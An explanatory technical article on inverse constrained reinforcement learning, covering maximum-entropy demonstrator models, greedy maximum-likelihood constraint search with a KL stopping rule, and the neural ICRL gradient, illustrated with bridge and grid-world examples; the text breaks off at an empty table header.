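# Inferring forbidden states and actions from safe demonstrations: maximum-likelihood and maximum-entropy inverse constraint learning

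## The problem and the model of the demonstrator

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer unwritten constraints from the behaviour of people or machines that already obey them. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The reward rarely covers everything that matters to the designer. If a car is rewarded only for a short journey, nothing in the reward discourages it from running red lights, and a designer who tries to write down every missing rule will forget some. But many people drive well, and recordings of their driving reflect the rules even if nobody has expressed them mathematically. ICRL takes such recordings, together with a reward the designer can specify, and returns a constraint that can restrict new agents.

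*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a cartoon of two bridges. An agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches a goal, and the lower bridge is the shorter route. A lion occupies that bridge in the real world but not in the simulator where the agent trains. An agent that maximises reward therefore learns to take the lower bridge, and in the real world the lion eats it. A demonstrator who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge and gives up some reward. The recording of the demonstration doesn't include the lion, but the fact that a capable demonstrator gave up reward makes it likely that something rules out the lower bridge. The next agent can then train with that bridge closed.

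### States, actions and constraint sets

The methods describe the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities p(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s,a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and its reward r(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, J(π).

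A constraint set C is a set of state-action pairs that no permitted trajectory may contain. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a general-purpose model of cars, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For a particular car on a particular road, a speed limit may rule out every state above 100 km/h, and a weak engine may rule out every acceleration above 4 m/s². The first constraint is legal and the second is physical, but in both cases the excluded state-action pairs never appear in recordings of that car.

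The nominal environment is the model without these restrictions, with its known reward. It is often generic, like the car model, but it can also be a snapshot of a particular place at an earlier time. In one experiment, Scobee and Sastry recorded people walking through an empty space and learned a reward from those walks. They then used new recordings to look for an obstacle that had appeared since, so the inferred constraint in that case is a change in the space.

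A constrained MDP expresses the same idea with numbers instead of a list. It adds a cost function c(s,a) and a budget α, and the agent must maximise J(π) while keeping its expected total cost J^c(π) at or below α. If costs are never negative and α is zero, the constraint is hard, meaning that any chance of visiting a pair with non-zero cost breaks it. The constraint set is then the set of pairs with non-zero cost, and the size of those costs does not matter. If α is above zero, the constraint is soft. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a soft constraint permits even very costly pairs if the agent visits them rarely enough. For a courier, a limit on how often deliveries may be late is a soft constraint, and a ban on entering pedestrian streets is a hard one. Anwar and colleagues consider only hard constraints,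 on the grounds that safety rules and physical limits are often hard.

### The Lagrange multiplier

A common way to train an agent under a constraint is to put a price on breaking it. The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ, and the constrained problem becomes

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J(π) − λ · (J^c(π) − α).

Suppose the agent in the cartoon chooses once between the two bridges. Taking the lower bridge gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and taking the upper bridge gives a reward of 9 and no cost. The rewards come from a shortest-path example in the survey by Liu and colleagues. If the agent takes the lower bridge with probability p, the expected reward is 9 + p and the expected cost is p. With a soft budget of α = 0.2, the best policy takes the lower bridge with probability 0.2 and earns 9.2 on average.

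With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the objective becomes 9 + p − λ(p − 0.2). If λ is below 1, the agent does best by always taking the lower bridge. If λ is above 1, it does best by never taking it. At λ = 1, every value of p scores 9.2. The correct penalty is therefore 1, the reward gained per unit of cost, but an agent that maximizes this objective has no reason to choose p = 0.2 over any other value. Szepesvári (2020), in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains why the difficulty is general. An MDP with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained MDP sometimes has none, so merging reward and cost into one number can lose the solution even when the conversion rate is right. A hard constraint (α = 0) avoids the problem in the bridge example, because the right answer is then p = 0, which any λ above 1 produces.

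How large the multiplier λ must be to enforce a constraint depends on the reward at stake, which nobody knows in advance for a real task. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, therefore adjust λ during training. The agent learns from the penalised reward r − λc, while λ changes more slowly, rising when the agent exceeds its limit and falling when it is under the limit, but never going below zero. Their experiments on six simulated robots, which had to keep average motor torque under 25%, show that a fixed multiplier too low for one robot can be too high for another. A multiplier of 0.1 left the Swimmer robot at 32.8% torque. The same multiplier on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, cut torque to 13.9% and reward from about 2,990 to roughly zero. With the adaptive multiplier, HalfCheetah earned a reward of 1,547 at 26.7% torque, slightly over the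 limit, and Swimmer met the limit at 24%.

Adjusting the multiplier automatically does not always solve the problem either. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents on eight standard safety tasks with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, and compared the results with two automatic update rules. The best multiplier varied strongly from task to task, and neither update rule was consistently better. Anwar and colleagues, and many after them, solve a constrained problem of this sort for each new guess at the constraint, so errors in solving it affect the constraint that ICRL infers.

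### Inferring a reward and inferring a constraint

Inverse reinforcement learning, which predates ICRL, uses demonstrations to infer the reward that the demonstrator was pursuing. The answer is never unique, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal and is therefore consistent with any demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that rewards which fit the demonstrations equally well may lead to different behaviour in states that the demonstrator never visited.

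ICRL holds the reward fixed and infers what the demonstrator must have been avoiding. Some papers, including *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), call this inverse constraint learning. An inverse reinforcement learner could explain the detour in the cartoon by a penalty of 1.5 on the lower bridge, which reduces its value to 8.5, below the upper bridge's 9. An ICRL method would explain it by a ban on the lower bridge. Both reproduce the demonstration. But if the upper route becomes longer and its value falls to 8, an agent with the penalty takes the lower bridge and meets the lion, while an agent with the ban still takes the upper one. Liu and colleagues use this example to argue that constraints carry over to new rewards in a way that penalties do not. Their argument holds if the demonstrator's rule is absolute. If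 the demonstrator merely disliked the lower bridge, the penalty would be the more accurate description and the ban would be too strict.

ICRL methods take the reward as known mainly because many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same behaviour, and fixing the reward makes the constraint easier to identify. Anwar and colleagues add the practical reason that a designer can usually write the main task ("get to the goal quickly") as a simple reward, but the list of things not to do along the way is hard to write.

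Even with the reward fixed, several constraints may fit the demonstrations. Banning everything the demonstrators did not do always fits perfectly, but it would stop another agent from doing anything new. Forbidding harmless behaviour only because no demonstrator happened to show it is called over-constraining. To choose among constraints that all fit, a method needs a model of what demonstrators would probably have done without each constraint.

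### The maximum-entropy model

The usual account comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to learn drivers' route preferences. Many probability distributions over routes agree with the recorded averages, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, because it adds no preference that the data do not call for. The result is a distribution in which routes with equal reward are equally likely and better routes are exponentially more likely. Scobee and Sastry write it with a parameter β and an explicit test for whether the environment permits a trajectory:

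P(τ) = exp(β · r(τ)) / Z if τ is allowed, and P(τ) = 0 otherwise.

The partition function Z is the sum of exp(β · r(τ)) over all allowed trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. An agent that maximises its expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy of its behaviour produces the same distribution. Setting the derivative of this objective to zero gives log P(τ) = β · r(τ) plus a constant, which is the formula above. Anwar and colleagues use this equivalence to train policies that follow the model without computing Z.

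The parameter β measures how closely the demonstrator follows the reward. If we add a third route to the cartoon, which wanders before crossing the upper bridge and earns a reward of 7, the probabilities are as follows.

| Route | Reward | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 1, lower bridge closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bridge | 10 | 33.3% | 70.5% | 99.3% | 0 |
| Upper bridge | 9 | 33.3% | 25.9% | 0.7% | 88.1% |
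| Upper bridge, wandering | 7 | 33.3% | 3.5% | under 0.1% | 11.9% |

At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, regardless of reward. As β grows, the best allowed route takes nearly all the probability, and in the limit the demonstrator never errs. In between, the demonstrator makes mistakes, but mistakes that lose more reward are less likely. At β = 1, one walker on the upper bridge is unremarkable, but the probability that ten independent walkers all choose the direct upper route is about one in 700,000 in the nominal environment, against 28% with the lower bridge closed. The methods that follow compare candidate bans in this way.

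Because β only multiplies the reward, an analyst can include it in the reward, as Scobee and Sastry do. Assuming a known reward then also means assuming how strongly demonstrators respond to it, which is much more than knowing that they want to reach the goal. In the table, a walker on the upper bridge is either common or a one-in-150 event depending on β, which the recordings do not contain.

There is some evidence that people behave roughly as the model describes. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles of driving in twelve weeks. On trips held back for testing, its most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a prediction based on travel time alone. That is a real improvement, but a test of predicted routes gives little evidence of whether the model assigns the right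 probability to rarely taken ones, and ICRL relies on the routes missing from the demonstrations. The formula is also exact only where actions have certain outcomes. Random outcomes call for causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

### Three standing assumptions

Most ICRL methods assume that the demonstrators are safe, that they are nearly optimal, and that someone can simulate the nominal environment.

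If the constraint is hard, every demonstration must satisfy it. The model gives probability zero to any trajectory that contains a forbidden state-action pair, so one recorded driver who runs one red light rules out "never run a red light" as a candidate. Scobee and Sastry warn that their method may then learn a less restrictive constraint than the true one.

The absence of an action from the demonstrations suggests that it is forbidden only if the demonstrator is near-optimal. Liu and colleagues model the demonstrator as boundedly rational, giving every permitted action at least some probability, so an attractive action that never occurs in a large set of recordings was probably forbidden. This inference depends on knowing which actions the demonstrator finds attractive. A walker who takes the upper bridge for the view leaves the same recording as one who takes it out of fear of a lion,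 and a method that assumes walkers care only about speed will infer a ban from both. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) calls it restrictive to assume a fully known reward and a single type of expert. Its method groups demonstrators by preference and learns a reward for each group, along with the constraints that all the groups share.

The simulator is necessary because each candidate constraint changes what a reward-seeking agent would do, and the usual way to find out how is to train one and observe its behaviour. Constrained inverse optimal control, a related approach from control theory, avoids this training by using the conditions that any locally optimal path must satisfy, but it typically needs the equations of motion and a constraint of known form. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*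 (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) explains that ICRL can handle unknown dynamics and constraints of almost any shape, but requires long, resource-intensive exploration. Forbidden moves are harmless in a simulator, but where no good simulator exists, the agent must explore on real equipment and can break the constraint before it has learned it.

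## Greedy search for the likeliest constraints

The detour in the bridge cartoon is informative because the lower bridge would have earned more reward. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) builds an algorithm on this observation. If a demonstrator is optimal, any trajectory that earns more reward than the demonstrated one and respects every known limit must break a rule that the designer has not written down. One safe demonstration therefore yields many unsafe trajectories without anyone having to perform them. A year later, Scobee and Sastry extended the idea with a principled way to rank the many constraints that fit the same demonstrations.

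### Better trajectories not taken

Chou and colleagues assume that the designer knows the cost of any trajectory, the equations of motion, the limits on the controls, and where each task starts and ends. For each demonstration, their algorithm samples trajectories that complete the same task at a lower cost. It then divides the space into cells and searches for a way to mark each cell 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe) so that the marks add up to 0 along every demonstration and to at least 1 along every lower-cost trajectory.

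If a lower-cost trajectory passes through twenty cells, we can infer only that at least one of them is unsafe. The algorithm therefore also samples trajectories that differ from the demonstration only over a short stretch. If moving a single point lowers the trajectory's cost, the point's new position must be unsafe.

On a 5-by-5 grid this reasoning removes most of the ambiguity. Chou and colleagues made a U-shaped group of cells forbidden and supplied four demonstrations. There are 2^25, or about 33.5 million, candidate forbidden sets. Only 256 remain after excluding those that contain a cell the demonstrations cross, and the lower-cost trajectories reduce these to 3. No further demonstration could separate the three, because they differ only in two cells and no task has a shortcut through only one of them.

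Larger problems leave far more than three candidates. Chou and colleagues prove that a state can be shown for certain to be unsafe only if it lies within one time step's travel of the edge of the forbidden region, so the deep interior of an obstacle always stays uncertain. Attributing a violation to one state requires knowing that every other state on the trajectory is safe, so the unsafe state must be one step from a safe one.

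To choose among the sets that fit, Chou and colleagues let the designer supply an "energy function" that scores them. In their experiments it favours smooth regions by penalising each cell that differs from its neighbours. Scobee and Sastry object that the method offers no way to decide which scoring function would rank the sets correctly. For example, a preference for smooth regions may work for a boulder but not for a thin painted line.

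The logic also depends on an optimal demonstrator. When people steered a simulated car round an obstacle, Chou and colleagues had to assume how far from optimal the driving was. They treated a trajectory with less than 90% of the demonstration's cost as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability of being unsafe fell steadily from one to zero. That experiment had the highest error in the paper. Scobee and Sastry's maximum-entropy model both allows for mistakes and assigns every candidate constraint a likelihood.

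### The likeliest constraint removes the most probability

Suppose there are N independent demonstrations, τ₁ to τ_N, and call them D together. If all constraint sets are equally plausible beforehand, the most probable set given D is the one under which D is most probable. Under the maximum-entropy model, with β absorbed into the reward, that probability is

P(D | C) = exp(r(τ₁) + … + r(τ_N)) / Z(C)^N if C excludes none of the demonstrations, and 0 otherwise.

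The reward is known and the demonstrations are fixed, so the numerator of the likelihood is the same for every constraint set that excludes no demonstration, and only the partition function Z(C) changes. The most likely of these sets is therefore the one with the smallest Z(C).

Each trajectory that C forbids takes its exp(r(τ)) out of the sum. In the nominal environment, with partition function Z₀, that trajectory had probability exp(r(τ)) / Z₀. Adding up all the forbidden trajectories gives

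Z(C) = Z₀ · (1 − q(C)),

where q(C) is the total probability, in the nominal environment, of the trajectories that C forbids. Making Z(C) small is the same as making q(C) large. So the best constraint is the one that rules out as much as possible of what a reward-seeking agent would otherwise have done, without ruling out anything a demonstrator did.

Suppose four routes lead to the same goal, with rewards of −1, −2, −3 and −8. Every demonstrator takes the route worth −3. Each of the other three routes crosses a cell that no other route uses, so banning that cell closes only that route.

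| Route | Reward | No ban | A's cell banned | A's and B's cells banned | A's, B's and D's cells banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −2 | 24.5% | 73.0% | 0 | 0 |
| C (demonstrated) | −3 | 9.0% | 26.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| D | −8 | 0.06% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0 |

In the nominal environment the demonstrated route has a probability of only 9.0%, so it is unlikely that every demonstrator would take it. The best single ban is the one on A's cell. It removes 66.5% of the probability and raises the demonstrated route to 26.8%. Banning B's cell next raises it to 99.3%. Banning D's cell as well would gain almost nothing, because the route through it is so poor that hardly anyone would take it even if it were open.

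Both the maximum-entropy model and the logic of Chou and colleagues cast suspicion on A and B, the two routes that are better than the demonstrated one. The maximum-entropy model also ranks A and B, and it assigns a little suspicion to D, which a method based on better trajectories ignores. That suspicion is small because we would expect D to be absent from the recordings whether or not its cell is forbidden, so its absence provides almost no evidence about the cell.

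### Why the candidates need a limit

If any set of state-action pairs may count as a constraint, the likeliest constraint bans every pair that the demonstrators did not show, because banning another such pair can lower Z but never raise it. The last column of the table, at 100%, shows this case. A 9-by-9 grid with eight moves per cell has up to 648 state-action pairs, and after a single demonstration of eight steps the likeliest constraint would leave eight of them open. Maximising likelihood causes this over-constraining even when the data and the model contain no errors.

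Scobee and Sastry consider three ways to prevent it. A designer can restrict the search to a library of plausible constraints, but someone has to compile the library. Alternatively, the objective can penalise the size of the constraint set, a version that Liu and colleagues write out in full in their survey. Minimising this objective exactly means comparing combinations of constraints, and a grid with 81 cells, eight moves and two kinds of coloured ground has 91 basic candidates and more than 10^27 combinations.

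Scobee and Sastry take the third approach, adding one small constraint at a time and stopping early. They call these minimal constraints. A state constraint bans every state-action pair that contains a given state, such as one cell of a floor. An action constraint bans one action everywhere, such as moving diagonally. A feature constraint bans every pair with a given property, such as stepping on grass. The algorithm treats being in a given state and taking a given action as properties too, so it can rank all the candidates together by how much probability each removes.

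Banning a state can leave a neighbouring state with no permitted action. An agent that arrives there is stuck, so the algorithm also bans every action that is certain to lead to that state. These bans may leave other states with no permitted action, so the algorithm repeats the step until nothing changes.

### Counting trajectories

To find the best candidate constraint, the search needs the proportion of trajectories that would violate each candidate. Listing every trajectory is impractical, since eight moves per step give over a billion ten-step sequences. Scobee and Sastry instead compute the proportions in two passes through time.

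The backward pass, from Ziebart and colleagues, starts at the time limit. For every state, it computes the sum of exponentiated rewards over all ways to continue from there. The probability of an action is its share of that sum, and these probabilities form the policy π that the demonstrator would follow under the constraints found so far.

The forward pass starts from the initial state and tracks where this policy leads. Let V(s,t) be the probability of being in state s at time t, and let H_i(s,t) be the probability of being in s at time t and having already met candidate i. Let m_i(s,a) be 1 if the pair (s,a) belongs to candidate i, and 0 otherwise. Then

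H_i(s′,t+1) = Σ over s and a of [H_i(s,t) + m_i(s,a) · (V(s,t) − H_i(s,t))] · π(a|s,t) · p(s′|s,a).

The factor V − H_i restricts new entries to trajectories that have not met the candidate before. Ziebart and colleagues' original forward pass counts every visit, so it can overstate the share of trajectories that a ban would remove. If 10% of trajectories enter a cell and stay there for five steps, the expected number of visits is 0.5, but banning the cell would remove only 10% of the trajectories. Summing H_i over all states at the last time step gives that 10%, and a single run gives this share for every candidate.

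The search then discards each candidate that appears in any demonstration, bans the remaining candidate with the highest share, and runs both passes again with that ban in place. It repeats the passes because walkers who lose their best route move to others. In the table, B's share rises from 24.5% to 73.0% once A is closed.

### What the greedy choice guarantees

Picking a fixed number of sets so that together they cover as much weight as possible is a classic problem called maximum coverage. Here the sets are the candidate constraints and the weight is the probability of the trajectories they remove. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient way to solve every case exactly. Hochbaum and Pathria (1998), in *Analysis of the greedy approach in problems of maximum k‐coverage*, prove that the greedy method, which always adds the set that covers most of what is still uncovered,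 reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage, or about 63%. Scobee and Sastry carry the proof over. After i rounds, the probability removed is at least

1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i

times what the best combination of i constraints would remove. The factor is 100% for one constraint, 75% for two, 70% for three and 65% for ten.

A small example comes close to the worst case for two constraints. Suppose there are five routes, and the demonstrated one has a probability of 1%. Of the other four, two pass a left gate and two pass a right gate. In each pair, one route also runs through a shared crossing and has a probability of 25.5%, and the other has a probability of 24%. Banning both gates removes 99% of the probability. But the greedy search bans the crossing first, because that removes 51%, while banning either gate removes 49.5%. Banning either gate next removes another 24%, for a total of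 75%.

The guarantee covers how much probability the search removes, but the likelihood depends on how much remains. The demonstrated route has 100% of the remaining probability when both gates are banned, but only 4% when the crossing and one gate are banned. This makes ten demonstrations 25 to the tenth power times likelier with both gates banned. In this example the search recovers in the next round by banning the other gate, which also brings the demonstrated route to 100%. However, it never withdraws a ban, so the crossing stays closed even though banning the two gates is enough to explain the demonstrations. The guarantee therefore doesn't ensure that the banned cells are the forbidden ones.

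The search also tends to favor larger constraints, because a larger region can account for more of a demonstrator's detours. If one green cell is forbidden and no demonstration touches any green cell, banning all green cells removes at least as much probability as banning the one, so the search will usually select the broader ban. Scobee and Sastry count it as a strength that their method compares states, actions and features directly. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) advises using candidates of equal size, which is the better approach wherever the list mixes single cells with properties that cover much of the map.

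### The stopping rule

Left to run, the greedy search would end in the same place as the unrestricted one, with every undemonstrated candidate banned. Scobee and Sastry stop it with a threshold on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares P_D, the distribution of trajectories in the recordings, with P_C, the distribution that the model predicts under the constraints so far:

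KL = Σ over τ of P_D(τ) · log(P_D(τ) / P_C(τ)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. After choosing a candidate ban, the algorithm computes how much the ban would lower the divergence, and stops without adding it if the drop is at or below the threshold. A threshold on the likelihood would not work, because the likelihood of a set of recordings shrinks with each one added, however typical it is.

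In the four-route example the divergence starts at 2.41. Banning A's cell lowers it by 1.09 and banning B's cell by a further 1.31. Banning D's cell would lower it by 0.007. With Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, the search bans A's and B's cells and leaves D's open.

Only the log Z(C) term of the divergence depends on the constraints, so a ban that removes a share q of the remaining probability lowers the divergence by −log(1 − q), using natural logarithms. With a threshold of 0.1, the search therefore adds a ban only if it removes more than about 9.5% of the remaining probability. In the last step of the example, q is 0.7%, far below that minimum.

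The search does not show that the cells it leaves open are safe. If D's cell also hides a lion, the search will not find it. This hardly matters under the original reward, since an agent would take that route less than once in a hundred trips. But under a new reward that makes route D attractive, the agent would walk into the lion. The claim that constraints carry over to new tasks therefore holds only for constraints that the old task gave an agent a reason to violate.

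The drop does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so the threshold is the same for five as for five hundred. Suppose 20% of trajectories would cross a harmless cell. Five demonstrations would all miss it by chance 33% of the time, and banning it would then lower the divergence by 0.22, making it a strong candidate for a false ban. A hundred demonstrations would all miss it only about twice in ten billion tries. The stopping rule is the same for both, even though a hundred misses are nearly conclusive evidence of a constraint and five are weak evidence.

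Stocking and colleagues offer a partial remedy with Bayes' rule. If p is the prior probability that a cell is forbidden and a fraction f of unconstrained trajectories would cross it, then after N demonstrations that all avoid it the probability that it is forbidden becomes

p / (p + (1 − p) · (1 − f)^N).

For the 20% cell and a prior of one half, this gives a posterior probability of 75% after five demonstrations and 99% after twenty. The calculation assumes at most one constraint. Stocking and colleagues note that doing the same for all combinations of constraints quickly becomes intractable.

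The rule can also stop too soon, since it considers only the next ban. Suppose nineteen undemonstrated routes are exactly as good as the demonstrated one, and each crosses its own cell. Every route has a probability of 5%, so the best ban lowers the divergence by only 0.05, and the search stops without banning anything. It does so even if a hundred demonstrators have all taken the same route, which would be extremely improbable in the nominal environment. A lower threshold would catch this case but cause more false bans elsewhere.

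### A grid world and sixteen walkers

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on an artificial 9-by-9 grid in which some cells are green and some are blue. An agent moves from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner, one cell at a time in any of eight directions, and its reward is the negative of the distance it covers. The true environment forbids certain states, actions and features. Scobee and Sastry drew 100 demonstrations from its maximum-entropy model. Starting from the nominal version, which has no constraints, the search added a feature constraint, then an action constraint, then state constraints, all of which matched the true ones.

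The search never found one of the true constraints, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner has almost no reason to move that way, so banning the move removes hardly any probability, as with route D.

Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations and measured the proportion of selected constraints that were false, averaged over ten independent draws for each setting. Lower thresholds gave more false constraints, and more demonstrations gave fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the demonstrations very closely even though many of its constraints were wrong. Good agreement with the demonstrations is therefore no evidence that the constraints are right, and the same caution applies to any method evaluated by how well it reproduces its own data. Scobee and Sastry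 chose a threshold of 0.1 as a compromise between avoiding false constraints and fitting the demonstrations.

This test is easier for the method because the demonstrations came from the same model that the search uses to interpret them, with the correct reward and the correct level of randomness. The second experiment, in which 16 volunteers walked round an obstacle on the floor, removes that advantage. Scobee and Sastry mapped the walks onto a grid of one-foot squares and allowed only state constraints. They took the reward from earlier walks through the empty space. This deals with the problem of the unknown β, because a reward fitted to real walks already reflects how strongly people respond to distance. Few applications will have recordings from both before and after a constraint was added.

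The search found an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it marked only some of the obstacle's cells and also banned three free cells. Once some of the obstacle's cells are banned, visits to the rest are unlikely, so banning any one of the rest would remove too little probability to pass the threshold. Chou and colleagues' theorem sets a similar limit on what can be proved from a demonstrator's detours. For another walker with the same stride, a partial outline works nearly as well as the full shape, but it doesn't stop an agent that can step over it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that a lower threshold would fill in more of the obstacle but might also ban more free cells.

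Later tests of greedy search show the same pattern. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* learns rewards as well as constraints, and applies the same search and threshold to walkers who like grass and walkers who like rocks, none of whom may enter water. Over 50 runs with a threshold of 0.05, on average about 13% of the tiles the search banned were harmless, and it missed about 5% of the forbidden ones. The false bans fell on tiles that neither type of walker had visited.

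The paper also reports fewer false positives at a threshold of 2.0 than at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.5, but this comparison counts only false bans. At 2.0, a ban has to remove 86% of the remaining probability when there is one type of demonstrator. In the four-route example, the search would leave even A's cell open at that threshold.

The same study compared its method with a maximum-likelihood search that takes the reward as given. On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error between inferred and true constraints was 0.25 for that search and 0.027 for the new method. Separating the two types of walker explains little of this gap, because in a separate test the new method's error was 0.027 with one reward for everyone and 0.023 with two. Learning the reward from the data seems to have mattered more, which suggests that a greedy search can be much less accurate when its assumed reward is wrong.

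### The cost of enumeration

Every round of the search requires a backward and a forward pass. For each time step, state and action, the forward pass updates one number per candidate. Doubling the side of a square grid quadruples the number of states and candidate cells and doubles the time needed to cross the grid, so a forward pass takes about 32 times as much work. The search also needs more rounds, because the same obstacle now consists of more cells. Forbidding a smaller cell removes less probability, so a threshold that worked on the coarse grid may reject every candidate on the fine one.

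*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference* gives a lower estimate, with running time proportional to states times actions times trajectory length. This estimate treats the number of candidates tested in each round as a constant, and it predicts that going from a 5-by-5 to a 10-by-10 grid multiplies the running time by eight. The measured time rose from about 0.3 to just under 1.6 seconds for short trajectories, and from about 0.4 to nearly 4.7 seconds, almost twelvefold, for long ones. The search is very fast on problems this small. On a 5-by-5 grid, the neural method of Anwar and colleagues took about thirty times as long as a maximum-likelihood search.

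The number of dimensions is the harder limit. Stocking and colleagues applied the search to a pendulum, whose state consists of an angle and a speed. They divided the states into 100 to 1,600 cells and computed, for every cell and torque level, where the pendulum would be a moment later. They used 100 candidate constraint regions with every grid, so a finer grid improved the model of the motion without changing the size of the candidates. After nine demonstrations, the true constraint ranked among the five most likely at every grid size, provided the time step was suitable. Going from 100 to 400 cells helped a little, and finer grids added almost nothing.

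Stocking and colleagues next modelled a person rising from a chair as a pendulum that can change length, since patients with stiff or painful joints might avoid certain postures. The model's four dimensions are angle, length and their two speeds. With ten cells each for angle and length and five for each speed, the grid has 2,500 states. With 15 actions, inference from five simulated demonstrations took about five minutes on one processor core. The two likeliest regions matched the true constraint well. The computation can be done before the patient arrives if the start and end positions are known, which makes the method practical for a clinic. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and at ten cells per dimension it would have a million states for a six-dimensional system and a trillion for a twelve-dimensional one.

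The integer program of Chou and colleagues has the same weakness. In problems with only a few dimensions, sampling the lower-cost trajectories took four and a half minutes to two hours on a laptop, and solving for the cells took another two to four and a half minutes. They call the grid the method's largest shortcoming.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* describes a method that uses sampling to avoid enumerating states. It trains a policy by deep reinforcement learning to follow the maximum-entropy distribution, draws trajectories from the policy, and counts how many cross each candidate region. If the dynamics and the objective are known in advance, this work can happen offline, and the inference can then run in real time. Someone still has to draw up the list of candidate regions.

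According to Anwar and colleagues, the two main limitations of Scobee and Sastry's search are that it requires a table of states and known transition probabilities. They argue that checking state-action pairs one by one is usually intractable when states and actions are continuous, so they train a neural network to classify pairs as allowed or forbidden. Over-constraining remains a problem with the network because it comes from the likelihood itself. One remedy is to require a single constraint to account for demonstrations of several different tasks.

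## A neural network in place of the search

Anwar and colleagues train their network to maximise the same likelihood as the greedy search. Besides the demonstrations and the reward, they need only a simulator in which an agent can practise. They called their method ICRL, but that name now refers to the whole family of methods, so "neural ICRL" is clearer. Shehryar Malik was listed first when they presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2021, and later papers usually cite it as Malik and colleagues.

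### From a set to a function

In the greedy search, a state-action pair is either allowed or forbidden. Neural ICRL instead gives each pair a number φ(s,a) between 0 and 1, called its feasibility. A value near 1 means the pair is allowed, and a value near 0 means it is forbidden. A network with weights θ takes the state and action and computes a raw score x, which a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns into φ.

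The feasibility of a whole trajectory is the product over its steps:

φ(τ) = φ(s₁,a₁) · φ(s₂,a₂) · … · φ(s_T,a_T).

One step with φ close to 0 brings the product close to 0, just as one forbidden step breaks a hard constraint. Putting this product in place of the allowed-or-forbidden test in the maximum-entropy model gives

P(τ) = exp(β · r(τ)) · φ(τ) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(β · r(τ)) · φ(τ) over all trajectories. The average log-likelihood of N demonstrations is then

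L(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ [β · r(τᵢ) + log φ(τᵢ)] − log Z(θ).

Raising φ on the demonstrations increases the log φ term, and lowering φ on other trajectories that earn high rewards shrinks Z. The greedy search has the same two aims, but it can only change the set of bans by a whole ban at a time. Because φ can change by a small amount, a computer can work out which small change to θ improves the likelihood fastest.

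### The gradient

That direction is the gradient of L with respect to θ, written ∇L. The reward term doesn't depend on θ and drops out. The gradient of log Z is the sum of exp(β · r(τ)) · ∇φ(τ) over all trajectories, divided by Z. For any positive function, ∇φ = φ · ∇log φ, so this equals the sum of

[exp(β · r(τ)) · φ(τ) / Z] · ∇log φ(τ).

The bracket is P(τ), the probability of the trajectory under the current φ. The sum is therefore an average over the trajectories of an agent that follows the current constraint, and the whole gradient is

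∇L = (average of ∇log φ(τ) over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇log φ(τ) over the current agent's trajectories).

Nobody has to compute Z, because running the agent in the simulator supplies the second average.

The formula is easiest to read if every state-action pair has its own raw score, with no network connecting them. The gradient for one pair's score is then

(1 − φ) · (average visits per demonstration − average visits per agent trajectory).

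Training raises the feasibility of pairs that the demonstrators visit more often than the agent does, and lowers it for pairs that the agent visits more often. The gradient is zero when both visit every pair whose φ is below 1 equally often. In a real network the scores share weights, so the gradient is zero whenever the average of ∇log φ is the same for both, which is a looser condition. Anwar and colleagues loosely describe this on their conference poster as matching the average soft cost of the demonstrator and the agent.

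In the cartoon with two bridges, the route over the lower bridge has a reward of 10. Two routes cross the upper bridge, one with a reward of 9 and a wandering one with a reward of 7. Suppose β is 1, each bridge is a single state-action pair with its own φ, and every demonstrator takes the upper bridge.

| φ, lower bridge | φ, upper bridge | Agent's runs over the lower bridge | Gradient, lower bridge | Gradient, upper bridge |
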